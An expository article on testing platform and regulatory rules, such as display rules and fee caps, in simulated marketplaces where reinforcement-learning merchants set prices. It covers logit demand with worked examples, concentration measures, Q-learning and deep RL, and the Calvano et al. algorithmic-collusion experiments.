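# Testing platform and regulatory rules in simulated marketplaces with learning merchants

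## What a simulated marketplace with learning merchants is, and the steps of a policy test

A simulated marketplace with learning merchants is a computer model of a market in which artificial sellers set prices, see what they earn and adjust their behaviour. Economists and computer scientists use such models to estimate what a new rule would do before a platform or government imposes it on real traders. For example, an online retailer might want to know whether showing customers only the cheaper sellers of a product would lower prices once the sellers had adapted. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested this rule in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, using sellers that learn to set their own prices.

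Such a model has up to four kinds of participant. Customers arrive, compare the products they can see and buy one or none. A formula called logit choice usually converts prices and product quality into each seller's share of sales. Merchants, or sellers, set prices, and in some models also decide whether to stay in the market. The platform decides which sellers a customer sees and what fees to charge. A regulator outside the marketplace limits what the others may do, for example with a tax or a cap on fees. Many models omit one or more of these participants. Johnson and colleagues, for example, include no regulator, and their platform only applies the display rule.

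*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026) simulates a simple market in which three sellers each make 24 monthly pricing decisions. In each round, a seller looks at its own price, past sales and stock, then chooses a price within 30 percent of a reference price. The model divides the month's demand among the three sellers, adds random noise, credits each seller with its profit and updates the records for the next month. Even in a model this small, a modelling choice could drive a result. Unit cost is set at 70 percent of the selling price, so a seller that cuts its price also cuts its cost and can never sell at a loss. This makes the model poorly suited to testing a rule that works by pushing prices down towards cost.

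### Why people simulate

The effect of a rule depends on how people react to it. The day after Jersey City capped delivery-platform fees at 10 percent, Uber Eats added a $3 delivery fee for customers and shrank restaurants' delivery areas, as Wang, Ma and colleagues report in *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (2022).

Economists normally use equations to work out such reactions. The models of platform fees that they can solve on paper tend to assume one round of fee-setting, a fixed way of matching customers to sellers, and identical users. Without those simplifications, the equations soon become too hard to solve. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that finding the fees that maximise revenue is NP-hard (no known method solves every case in reasonable time) even with one buyer and two periods. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar argument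 about markets of competing AI agents, where the customers an agent gets depend on its earlier successes.

Johnson and colleagues prove that the display rule benefits customers if sellers compete and the platform hides no more than about 63 percent of them, but harms customers if sellers sustain perfect collusion. The proofs don't establish which case applies to sellers that use pricing software. After simulating such sellers, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) concluded in the published version that customers can gain, but that this may require a subtler rule that also depends on sellers' past behaviour.

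Past sales are little help in predicting the effects of a rule that nobody has tried. They show what merchants charged when every seller was visible, and merchants may charge something else when the more expensive sellers are hidden. A live trial would show how merchants respond, but it could harm real customers and merchants if the rule turned out badly. It may not give a clean comparison either. A retailer can apply the rule to half its customers, but a merchant that charges everybody the same price will set that price in response to both halves. Byrd, Hybinette and Balch (2019) give a more extreme example in *ABIDES*, a stock-market simulator. Nobody can both place and not place an order for a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. on a given day and compare the results, but a simulator can run the same day both ways.

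### From hand-written traders to learning ones

Byrd and colleagues built their simulator partly to address the economist Daniel Friedman's objection that traders in a simulated market do not choose their strategies, because the modeller has to write them in. This is a serious problem for testing the display rule, because a modeller who writes sellers that always undercut each other has largely decided the answer in advance.

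Agent-based models simulate many individual decision-makers, whose dealings together produce the market's behaviour. In most early models, researchers wrote the agents' behaviour by hand. The traders that Gode and Sunder simulated in 1993 had no memory and learned nothing. Constrained only by a budget, they still traded as efficiently as experienced people in an auction where both buyers and sellers name prices. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) treats this result as an unresolved objection to its own, more elaborate traders, because some of what looks like clever behaviour may come from the rules of the market alone.

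The Santa Fe artificial stock market of the 1990s introduced traders that learn from experience. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, report that its prices moved in realistic bursts when traders learned, and stayed near the stock's correct value when the modellers gave traders a perfect understanding of its dividends. Soon afterwards, the company BiosGroup built a model of Nasdaq, in which some dealers learned, to predict what would happen when the market began quoting prices in pennies. Outkin (2012), who helped build the model, reports in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* that the available data supported most of its predictions. More recently, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) keeps the old mix of trader types but lets them learn how to behave, and *Agent Bazaar* (2026) puts language models into a simulated marketplace.

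Friedman's objection still partly applies, because the modeller decides what a merchant sees, what counts as its reward and how it learns, and each of these choices can affect the result.

### Learning, equilibrium and consumer surplus

Most of these merchants use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. A merchant starts with no information about how demand responds to price or what its rivals will do. It tries a price, receives the profit and revises its estimate of how good that price is in that situation. Over time it settles on the prices with the best estimates, but it occasionally tries others in case they are better, which is called exploration. Johnson and colleagues use Q-learning, a common version that keeps the estimates in a table. When several merchants learn at once, their behavior is not guaranteed to stabilize, because each is adapting to rivals that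 keep changing.

A merchant learns a strategy, which is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. Machine-learning papers call this mapping a policy, but officials use that word for a tax or a fee cap. It is therefore clearer to call the mapping a "strategy" and anything a platform or regulator imposes on the market a "rule". When a platform also learns, its strategy is the rule that merchants face.

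To judge whether the merchants' prices are high, researchers usually compare them with the Nash equilibrium of a single round of competition, a set of prices from which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. In one of the markets that Johnson and colleagues simulate, each unit costs a seller 1 and the equilibrium price is 1.473. Two sellers who coordinated to maximise their joint profit would charge 1.925. The learning sellers, with both products on display, averaged 1.682, a little under halfway between the two. Economists call a price above the one-round equilibrium supracompetitive. Such a price does not by itself show that the sellers learned to collude, because sellers that learned badly could also arrive at it.

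Prices are also an incomplete measure of what a rule does for customers. Consumer surplus is the value that customers get from their purchases beyond what they pay. A customer who would pay up to 12 for a blue mug priced at 9 gets a surplus of 3 from buying it. If she would pay up to 9 for a white mug priced at 7, that mug gives her a surplus of 2. If the platform hides the blue mug and she buys the white one, she pays less but loses 1 of surplus. To benefit customers, the display rule therefore has to lower prices enough to make up for the lost choice.

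Setting a marketplace rule is a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, in which one party commits to a rule and the others adapt to it. A platform leads its merchants in this way, and a regulator leads the platform. The leader must keep to its rule, so *Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated platform apply the same rule while sellers learn and while the model measures the outcome. Otherwise the platform could train the sellers under one rule and then switch to a more rewarding one, and the measured outcome would depend on their reaction to a rule no longer in force. The method does not require the followers to reach a Nash equilibrium. They can adapt in any well-defined way, but the best rule is then the best one for sellers who adapt in that way.

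### Who learns

In the most common design for testing a given rule, the merchants learn while the rule stays fixed. Johnson and colleagues use this design, as does *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020), in which merchants buy and sell a good such as coffee without seeing each other's prices. Each merchant earns the profit on its trades plus any change in the value of its stock, minus a penalty for holding a lot of it. The merchants differ in how many customers they can reach and how much stock they tolerate. Keeping the rule fixed works well when the modeller has a short list of candidate rules to try one at a time.

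In Wang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the platform learns and the merchants follow fixed formulas. Ten buyers and ten sellers decide from time to time whether to use the platform. Each compares what it would gain on and off the platform, adding a bonus for habit that grows the longer it has kept its current choice. A formula turns the comparison into a probability of joining. The platform learns which fees, or which ways of matching buyers to sellers, bring it the most revenue, while the regulator's taxes, caps and freezes restrict it or change its payoff. The model is good for finding out how a self-interested platform would get round a fee cap. It can't be used to answer the question about cheaper sellers, because sellers' prices are fixed and no seller can respond to a display rule by cutting its price.

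Gerstgrasser and colleagues let both the platform and the sellers learn. The platform searches for a display rule that raises consumer surplus, and for every rule it tries, two sellers learn their prices from scratch. The model then freezes the sellers' strategies and scores the rule. In one training run of the platform, the sellers relearn their prices 20,000 times. The search can find rules that nobody had thought to propose, but it can also find rules that happen to suit one kind of learner. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether their rules would keep their advantage with sellers that learn differently.

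### The steps of a test

A full test of the display rule has eight steps. Where no other source appears, the details are those of Johnson and colleagues.

1. State the rule and the outcome to measure. "Show the cheaper sellers" is too vague to program, since it leaves open how many sellers to show and what to do when prices tie. In the experiments some customers see every product and the rest see only one, almost always the cheapest, and the share in the second group runs from zero to 100 percent. The main outcome is consumer surplus.

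2. Build the market. Here it has two sellers, a unit cost of 1, fifteen permitted prices between 1 and 2.1, and customers who may also buy nothing.

3. Choose the learner. Each seller sees both prices from the previous round and receives its own profit as reward. It counts profit one round ahead at 95 percent of profit now, and it explores less and less as time goes on.

4. Calibrate, which means adjusting the model until its output matches figures from a real market. Johnson and colleagues do not do this. Their market is a stylised one that largely follows an earlier study of pricing algorithms, so its numbers are no forecast for any actual retailer. The Nasdaq model shows what calibration can involve. According to Outkin, its builders first matched the distribution of trade sizes, volumes and prices, and then the behaviour of individual dealers, using records that identified the dealers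 in each trade.

5. Let the merchants adapt without the rule. The run ends when neither seller's strategy has changed for 100,000 rounds. This baseline is necessary because learning sellers may charge more than the equilibrium price anyway. Comparing the rule's outcome with the textbook equilibrium would mix up the effect of the rule with the effect of the learning.

6. Let them adapt again with the rule. The sellers go back to their initial estimates and start exploring afresh. That gives a comparison between two settled markets, and it says little about the transition, when real merchants would bring their old habits with them.

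7. Measure after adaptation, over many seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random draws of one run. Johnson and colleagues average over the last 100,000 rounds of each run and then over 1,000 runs. Using the same seeds with and without the rule takes some of the luck out of the comparison, provided that one merchant's extra random draw does not shift everybody else's. Byrd and colleagues give each trader its own stream of random numbers for this reason. If the platform has learned its rule, the final measurement needs seeds that played no part in the search, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues use 25 fresh ones for each level of seller costs.

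8. Check the result. If a real market later adopts the rule, as Nasdaq did with penny prices, the modeller can compare prediction and outcome. Before that, the modeller can at least vary the settings that nobody can observe in a real market. Johnson and colleagues repeated their comparison for 10,000 combinations of learning speed and exploration, with 70 percent of customers seeing only one seller. The rule raised consumer surplus in about 83 percent of the combinations when the two products were close substitutes, and in about 13 percent when they were not.

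## Representing customers, sales and market shares

Merchants learn from their profits, which depend on sales, so a simulator needs a demand model, a formula or procedure for calculating sales from prices. The choice of demand model can determine much of the test's result.

Most research on learning sellers uses one of three demand models, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). Under all-or-nothing demand, the cheapest seller gets every customer. Under linear demand, a seller loses the same number of sales each time it raises its price by one unit. Under logit demand, cheaper sellers get more customers, but the others still get some. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, call logit demand the standard benchmark for research on collusion between algorithms. Studies tend to use only one model, although *Online Optimization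 Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) analyses all three.

### Logit demand

A customer in a logit model puts a value on each product: its quality a, minus its price p, plus a random amount for her own taste. Buying nothing also has a value, a_0 plus a random amount. She takes whichever option has the highest value. If the random amounts follow a bell-like curve called the extreme value distribution, seller i's share of all customers is

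share of i = exp((a_i − p_i)/μ) ÷ [sum of exp((a_j − p_j)/μ) over all displayed sellers j + exp(a_0/μ)]

where exp is the exponential function and μ measures how widely tastes vary. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits the economist Daniel McFadden with proving in 1974 that the formula implies this distribution. A modeller who uses the formula has therefore also made an assumption about tastes.

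Suppose two sellers each have a = 2 and a unit cost of 1, with a_0 = 0 and μ = 0.25. Calvano and colleagues chose these values for their 2020 study, and Johnson and colleagues largely adopted the market from that study. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same values for sellers run by language models. If seller 1 charges 1.50 and seller 2 charges 1.60, the exponential term is exp(0.5/0.25) = 7.39 for seller 1, exp(0.4/0.25) = 4.95 for seller 2 and exp(0) = 1 for buying nothing. Dividing each term by their sum, 13.34, gives about 55 percent of customers to seller 1 and 37 percent to seller 2, while 8 percent buy nothing. Profit per customer in the market is the margin times the share, so seller 1 earns 0.5 × 0.554 = 0.277 and seller 2 earns 0.6 × 0.371 = 0.223.

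*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) calculates consumer surplus from the same sum, as μ × ln(sum). Here that is 0.25 × ln(13.34), or about 0.65 per customer. A seller that the platform hides drops out of the sum and sells nothing. If the platform hides seller 2 and seller 1 keeps its price at 1.50, surplus falls to 0.53. Seller 1 would have to cut its price to about 1.37 to bring surplus back to 0.65.

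All of these figures depend on μ, which nobody can observe directly. The table keeps everything else the same and doubles it.

| | μ = 0.25 | μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's share, at 1.50 | 55% | 46% |
| Seller 2's share, at 1.60 | 37% | 37% |
| Customers who buy nothing | 8% | 17% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Seller 2's profit at 1.60 | 0.223 | 0.225 |
| Seller 2's profit if it matches 1.50 | 0.234 | 0.211 |
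| One-round equilibrium price | 1.47 | 1.80 |

Seller 2 gains by matching its rival's price when μ is smaller, but loses when μ is larger because fewer customers care enough about price to switch. The equilibrium also changes with μ, so a price of 1.68 is well above equilibrium in the first market and below it in the second. The same price would therefore look like possible collusion in one and hard competition in the other. It is also harder for the display rule to benefit customers in the second market. If the platform hides seller 2, seller 1 has to cut its price to 1.20 before customers are as well off as before.

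Surplus is higher in the right-hand column, even though prices are the same and more people buy nothing, because the formula includes the value of having a choice, which rises as tastes become more varied. Comparing surplus with and without a rule therefore makes sense at one value of μ, but not between markets with different values.

The value of buying nothing, a_0, matters mainly for collusion. Nisan and Zerah consider a market in which everybody has to buy. With the values used here, the equilibrium price in such a market would be 1.50, close to the 1.47 when customers can buy nothing, but colluding sellers would want to raise prices without limit because no customer could leave. In Lee's market, which has four sellers, 1.7 percent of customers buy nothing at the equilibrium price of 1.33, and 23.7 percent buy nothing at 2.05, the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Sales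 records don't list the people who looked and left, so a_0 is hard to measure. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) covers how to estimate demand when the share of customers who buy nothing is unknown.

The shares above are exact fractions of a very large population of customers. A simulator can instead draw customers one at a time. With 100 customers a round, seller 1 would sell 55 units on average and between 45 and 65 in most rounds, so it would have to learn to tell whether high sales came from a good price or from chance.

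### Market share, concentration and transaction size

The logit shares are fractions of all customers, including those who bought nothing, whereas market share is normally a fraction of purchases only. Seller 1 sold to 55 percent of customers, which gives it 60 percent of the units sold.

Market share can also mean a share of revenue. If one merchant sells 900 phone cases at 10 each and another sells 100 phones at 300 each, the first has 90 percent of the market by quantity and 23 percent by revenue. The modeller must use the definition that fits the demand model. *Semiparametric Estimation of a CES Demand System* (2015) explains that price responses depend on quantity shares in logit demand and on shares of spending in CES demand, a common alternative in which customers spread their spending over several products.

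Merchants' shares need not add up to 100 percent. *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* defines a merchant's share as its fraction of the total quantity customers trade, including what they trade with an outside facility at a public price. Suppose customers buy 500 units from one merchant, 300 from another and 200 from outside. The merchants' shares are 50 and 30 percent. If a fee cap then raised their combined share from 80 to 90 percent, the merchants would have won business from outside the marketplace, but rescaling the shares to add up to 100 percent would hide this change.

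The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent, it ranges from near zero for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Four equal sellers give an index of 4 × 25² = 2,500. The two sellers in the logit example, with 60 and 40 percent of sales, give 3,600 + 1,600 = 5,200. Using their shares of all customers, including those who bought nothing, would give about 4,440, so a report of the index should state which shares it uses.

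Two merchants with the same market share can run very different businesses. The transaction distribution shows the difference using percentiles of transaction size. The 90th percentile, for example, is the size that 90 percent of a merchant's transactions do not exceed. Each merchant below has a fifth of a 1,000-unit market.

| | Merchant A | Merchant B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 of 1 unit, 25 of 2, 15 of 6 | 4 of 8 units, 12 of 10, 4 of 12 |
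| Transactions | 100 | 20 |
| Units sold | 200 | 200 |
| 10th percentile | 1 | 8 |
| Median | 1 | 10 |
| 90th percentile | 6 | 12 |

A charge of 0.50 per transaction would cost merchant A 50 and merchant B 10. A simulator that matched their market shares but not their transaction sizes could badly misestimate the effect of this charge.

### Demand from a retailer's records

A modeller can try to estimate demand from real sales instead of assuming it. The three-seller market in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* calculates sales in two stages. First, CatBoost, a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees, predicts a product's monthly demand from its price. Amma, who built the market, fitted the model to about 19,000 rows of sales records covering a retailer's 50 best-selling products. It explained about 65 percent of the variation in demand in data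 held back from the fitting. The simulator adds random noise roughly the size of the model's errors. Second, a version of the logit formula divides the month's demand among the three sellers, with the intensity of competition set at β = 10.

The second stage does not come from the data. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Online Retail* dataset covers one British online gift shop from December 2010 to December 2011. It contains no rival's prices, so it cannot show how many customers would leave for a cheaper competitor. That depends on β, which takes the place of 1/μ in the logit formula. The value of β is an assumption, yet it is the most important number for testing most marketplace rules. If β multiplies the price as a fraction of the reference price, a seller 10 percent cheaper than its rival sells 2.7 times as much with β = 10, but would sell only 1.6 times as much with β = 5.

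The first stage has problems too. Many of the shop's customers were wholesalers. If large orders got a lower unit price, the records would show low prices alongside high sales even if no customer had responded to a price cut. The records also cover little more than a year, while each simulated run lasts two, so the data include hardly more than one Christmas season. Amma describes monthly data split into 160 periods for training and 40 for validation, but the records are too short for these to be calendar months. The sales records make the simulated volumes more realistic, but they are weak evidence about how customers would react to a rule.

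### Limited reach, auctions and memory

In the logit example every customer can buy from every displayed seller. Some models, such as the market with the outside facility, connect customers to only some of the merchants. This weakens competition even if tastes and costs stay the same. In the example with μ = 0.25, suppose that 20 percent of customers can reach only seller 1, 20 percent can reach only seller 2, and the rest can reach both. Seller 2 earns 0.233 by staying at 1.60 and 0.229 by matching its rival at 1.50, so it no longer gains by matching. A modeller who gets the connections wrong may attribute high prices to the merchants' learning when they come from customers who can reach only one seller.

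An auction determines sales through a matching procedure instead of a demand formula. *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (Mastio, Saves and colleagues, 2026) simulates 40 firms that trade an industrial by-product such as rubble. Each seller offers every buyer a price that includes transport, and each buyer picks the best offer within its fixed upper limit. Sellers accept their most profitable orders first until their stock runs out, and anyone still unsatisfied tries again in another round. A buyer who needs 10 units might get 6 from a seller at 85 and the other 4 from a second seller at 88, because the first has sold out. Logit demand does not allow for such shortages, since a logit seller can always fill every order.

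Sellers in this market also pay to dispose of whatever they don't sell, so the model can test something like a landfill tax. When buyers wanted twice as much as sellers had, prices stayed near the outside market price regardless of the disposal cost. When buyers wanted half as much as sellers had, a higher disposal cost pushed prices down. In areas dense with firms, prices fell below zero, so sellers paid buyers to take the material away.

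Mastio and colleagues then ran 20,000 simulations to see which settings mattered most. The density of firms alone explained 63 percent of the variation in how much of the possible local trade took place, and the disposal cost about 2 percent. These shares depend on the ranges tested. The simulations varied density ten-thousand-fold, but the disposal cost only between zero and twice the market price. Within one region, where density changes little, the disposal cost would explain more of the variation, so a landfill tax could still matter.

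Neither logit customers nor these buyers remember anything. If a logit seller raises its price for a month and then lowers it, its old share comes back at once. But in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, users' past choices affect their later ones. The sellers are language models that answer factual questions, and the customers are ten simulated users. In each step, five users pick a model according to their current preferences, with a little exploration, and then adjust those preferences based on whether the answer was correct. The experiment doesn't include prices. Market share is the fraction of questions a model received in the last ten steps, so it rises and falls during a run. Retention is measured separately, as the fraction of a user's next few questions that go to a model after she first tries it.

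The experiment started with six models and added a seventh after 100 steps. In one version the added model was Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven, and in the other it was DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average. In the second 100 steps, when all seven competed in both versions, Qwen3 received 58 percent of the questions if it had been there from the start and 36 percent if it had just been added. If shares had been proportional to accuracy, it would have received 29 percent. An early lead can therefore last, at least for a strong seller.

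Kim and colleagues, who designed the experiment, also suggest that a newcomer struggles to get its due share of a concentrated market, but their figures give this little support. DeepSeek V3.2 received 12.0 percent as a latecomer and 11.6 percent as an incumbent, while its due share based on accuracy was 13.2 percent. Every share in the results is a multiple of 0.2 percent, which is consistent with a single run of 500 questions. With only ten users, a few lucky early answers could explain some of the differences.

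The concentration index rose from 1,941 to 2,430 after Qwen3 joined and from 3,177 to 3,789 after DeepSeek V3.2 joined. A regulator who treated a higher index as a sign of harm would have objected to the arrival of the best product in the market.

### What each demand model rules out

A simulation cannot show an effect that its demand model leaves no room for. The table compares the versions described above.

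| | Entry and exit | Running out of stock | Effort of finding a seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | None | Never | None |
| Three sellers with retail data | None | Stock recorded, but no limit | None |
| Customers connected to some merchants | None | Never, since merchants can sell on credit | Unconnected merchants out of reach |
| Auction with transport costs | None | Yes | None, every seller makes an offer |
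| Users who remember answers | One entry, at a time the modeller sets | Never | Users learn by trying |

Logit demand makes it particularly hard to test whether a fee would drive sellers out of the market. A logit seller keeps some market share however high its price. If seller 2 in the example raised its price to 3.00, it would still have 0.2 percent of the market. Unless the modeller adds fixed costs, any price above unit cost brings a profit, so no seller has a reason to leave, and a fee that would close small shops in reality only reduces their profits in the model.

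Entry causes a different problem, because in logit the ratio between two options' shares does not depend on what else is available. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* illustrates this with a traveller who can go by car or by blue bus. If the bus company adds an identical red bus, logit predicts that the red bus will draw passengers from the car as well as from the blue bus. The same happens if a third seller joins the worked example with an exact copy of seller 2's product at 1.60. One would expect the two copies to split seller 2's 37 percent, but logit gives them 27 percent each and cuts seller 1 from 55 to 40 percent. It also raises consumer surplus from 0.65 to 0.73, although the copy offers customers nothing new. A test of a display rule could therefore overstate the harm of hiding near-identical listings.

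Logit is just as rigid about price changes. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) cites the economists Berry and Haile, who point out that two products with the same market share and similar prices get much the same markup and the same response to a rival's price, however different the products are. In the worked example, 88 percent of the customers who leave seller 2 after a small price rise go to seller 1, because seller 1 has 88 percent of the remaining customers. A luxury brand and a discount brand of equal size would gain equal numbers of the departing customers. An extension called nested logit partly fixes this by grouping similar products, so that a customer who leaves one product is more likely to choose another from the same group.

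Zhu (2026), in *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers*, shows that assumptions about how customers choose can matter with real data. Zhu fitted a logit model and a model in which customers see prices but must spend effort to learn about quality to a supermarket chain's canned-tuna sales. The two models gave largely similar estimates of how much a product's sales fall when its own price rises. In logit, however, the price rise always increases sales of the other products, while in the second model it can reduce their sales too and lead customers to stop buying canned tuna altogether. If a new platform fee led some merchants to raise their prices, a logit simulation would show their rivals gaining sales, but the other model could show sales falling across the whole category.

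## Giving merchants a way to learn

Besides a demand model, a simulator needs a way for merchants to learn better prices from past profits. Most research on collusion between pricing algorithms uses Q-learning for this, and many studies copy the market and the learner from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020).

### One Q-learning merchant

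In the earlier logit market with μ = 0.25, a seller starts each round by observing the prices that both sellers charged in the previous round. It then charges one of 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. This range starts just below the one-round equilibrium price of 1.473 and ends just above 1.925, the price that maximises joint profit. The seller's reward is its profit for the round.

There are 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The merchant keeps a table with a row for each pair and a column for each price it could charge next, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry is a Q-value, an estimate of the merchant's total profit if it charges that price after that pair and the best price in every later round. The total counts profit one round ahead at 95 percent of its value, profit two rounds ahead at about 90 percent, and so on. A steady profit of 0.20 per round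 therefore adds up to 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.00.

After each round, the merchant updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. Suppose, ignoring rounding to the grid, that the merchant charges 1.50 while its rival charges 1.60. As before, it earns 0.277. If the old value was 4.00, the learning rate is 0.15 and the best value in the next situation is 4.20, the new value is

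0.85 × 4.00 + 0.15 × (0.277 + 0.95 × 4.20) = 3.40 + 0.64 = 4.04

The merchant takes account of its rival's reactions through the best value in the next situation. A price cut may earn more today but lead to situations in which both sellers charge low prices. Those situations come to have low values, and after enough updates the value of the price cut falls too.

Learning is slow because each round updates only one of the 3,375 entries. The starting values are also arbitrary, and their influence takes time to fade. With a learning rate of 0.15, the starting value still has 44 percent of the weight in an entry after five updates and 4 percent after 20.

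To explore, the merchant picks a price at random in round t with probability exp(−βt), where β sets how fast exploration fades.

| Round | Chance of a random price, β = 0.000004 | Chance of a random price, β = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 37% |
| 500,000 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 0.005% |

With the smaller β, random exploration alone takes the merchant to each entry about 20 times on average.

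### From tables to neural networks

Each additional seller multiplies the number of situations by 15. Three sellers each need a table of about 50,000 entries, and four each need about 760,000. Ten sellers would face 15^10, or about 577 billion, situations, and each would need a table of about 8.6 trillion entries. A simulator that ran a million rounds a second would take at least 100 days to visit each entry once.

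Other features of a market also enlarge the table. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (2024), sellers have limited stock and limited time to sell it, so the right price depends on how much stock and time remain. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, sellers may choose any price within a range, and a table can't have a column for every possible price.

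A neural network replaces the table with a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) uses networks with two layers of 64 units. With one input for each seller's last price and one output for each of the 15 possible prices, such a network has about 5,300 weights for two sellers and 5,800 for ten. This is no smaller than the table for two sellers, but it makes the ten-seller market manageable.

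Deep Q-learning, or DQN, uses the network to calculate Q-values. The merchant logs the situation, price, profit and next situation from each round. For each update, it draws a random batch from the log and adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimates closer to the profit plus the discounted best Q-value in the next situation, the same target as with the table. It calculates this target with an older copy of the network so that the target doesn't change with every update. All situations share the same weights, so experience at a price of 1.50 also changes the estimate for 1.54. Merchants can each have their own network or share one.

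An actor-critic learner stores a strategy, called the actor, and an estimate of how much profit to expect from each situation, called the critic. The actor gives the probability of charging each price in each situation. When a price turns out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes the actor more likely to choose that price in similar situations and corrects the estimate. The merchant needs only the actor after training, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have. Brero and colleagues describe training a platform this way, with a critic that receives the sellers' Q-tables and an actor that receives only their prices.

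PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, also adjusts the strategy directly but limits how far one update can move it. Suppose a merchant charges 1.50 with a probability of 10 percent and the limit is a fifth of the current probability. Even if 1.50 was very profitable in the latest batch of rounds, raising its probability above 12 percent does not further increase the objective that the update maximizes. PPO learns from rounds played with its current strategy, whereas DQN keeps reusing old ones.

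### When every merchant is learning

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner will eventually find the best strategy if its environment follows fixed probabilities, it keeps trying every price in every situation, and some technical conditions hold. The proof does not apply to a market of several learners, because each merchant's environment includes the other merchants, who keep changing their strategies.

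In the worked update, the merchant earned 0.277 by charging 1.50 against a rival's 1.60. If the rival later learns to charge 1.50 in that situation, the same price earns only 0.234, so the merchant's once-accurate estimate is now too high. As the merchant corrects it, its behaviour changes, which makes the rival's estimates outdated. Each merchant's random exploration also adds noise to the other's profits. A DQN merchant has the added problem that its log contains reactions from strategies its rivals have abandoned.

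Nobody can guarantee in advance that the merchants will settle down, or that they will settle on a Nash equilibrium. Xu, Lee and Tan (2023), in *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, give this as their reason for simulating a market instead of solving it analytically. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) has since established conditions under which high prices persist, and a minimum probability that they emerge, for Q-learners that eventually stop experimenting, with any number of sellers and any finite price grid. For most models, though, the modeller still has to check after each run whether the merchants settled and whether any of them could have done better.

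### The experiment that set the standard

Calvano and colleagues tested whether independent learners would arrive at high prices, and whether their strategies would make undercutting those prices unprofitable. They put two identical Q-learning merchants in the logit market. The merchants could not communicate and had no information about demand. Their starting Q-values were the expected profits against a rival that chose prices at random.

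Calvano and colleagues tried 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with each of 100 values of β up to 0.00002, and ran every combination 1,000 times. A run ended when neither merchant's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and nearly all runs reached that point. They took about 400,000 rounds when exploration was limited and several million when it was extensive, with an average of 850,000 in the middle of the range. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) assumes one price change every 15 minutes, based on Amazon's repricing tool. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take 24 years.

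The main outcome was the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − equilibrium profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − equilibrium profit)

A gain of zero means that each seller earns 0.223, the profit in the one-round equilibrium, and a gain of 100 percent means that each earns 0.337, the profit under perfect coordination. The average gain was between 70 and 90 percent across all the combinations. For closer study, Calvano and colleagues chose a learning rate of 0.15 and a β of 0.000004, which gave a gain of 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32 per seller.

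In 28 percent of those runs, both sellers settled on the same constant price. That price was most often 1.78, and about half the time it was between 1.74 and 1.82. In another 37 percent, the sellers charged constant but different prices. In the rest, prices moved in a repeating cycle, usually two rounds long.

A price of 1.78 is 68 percent of the way from the equilibrium price to the joint-maximum price, but it gives sellers 87 percent of the extra profit, because profit changes little near its maximum. Comparisons between studies that measure prices and studies that measure profits are therefore easy to misread. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of merchants and report that prices rose 67 percent of the way to the joint-maximum price. That is much the same result as the 85 percent figure, which measures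 profit.

Calvano and colleagues checked in two ways whether the merchants had failed to learn. They first removed the conditions for collusion. When merchants valued the next round's profit at only 35 percent of the current round's, the gain fell to 16 percent, and merchants with no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. The price grid alone could account for about 12 percent, because the exact equilibrium price is not on it. They then calculated each merchant's best response to its rival's final strategy. In half of the runs, neither merchant could have done better in the situations that occurred, and the average loss across all runs was 0.2 percent.

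In the best-known part of the experiment, Calvano and colleagues took pairs of sellers that had settled, forced one to cut its price for one round, and then let both follow their learned strategies again. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and each earns 0.323. The most profitable one-round cut is to about 1.60, which raises the profit of the seller that cuts its price to 0.355. In the next round, both sellers charge about 1.54 and each earns roughly 0.25, so the seller that cut its price has already lost more than twice what it gained. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven rounds. On average, a cut reduced the seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent, and more than 95 percent of cuts were unprofitable.

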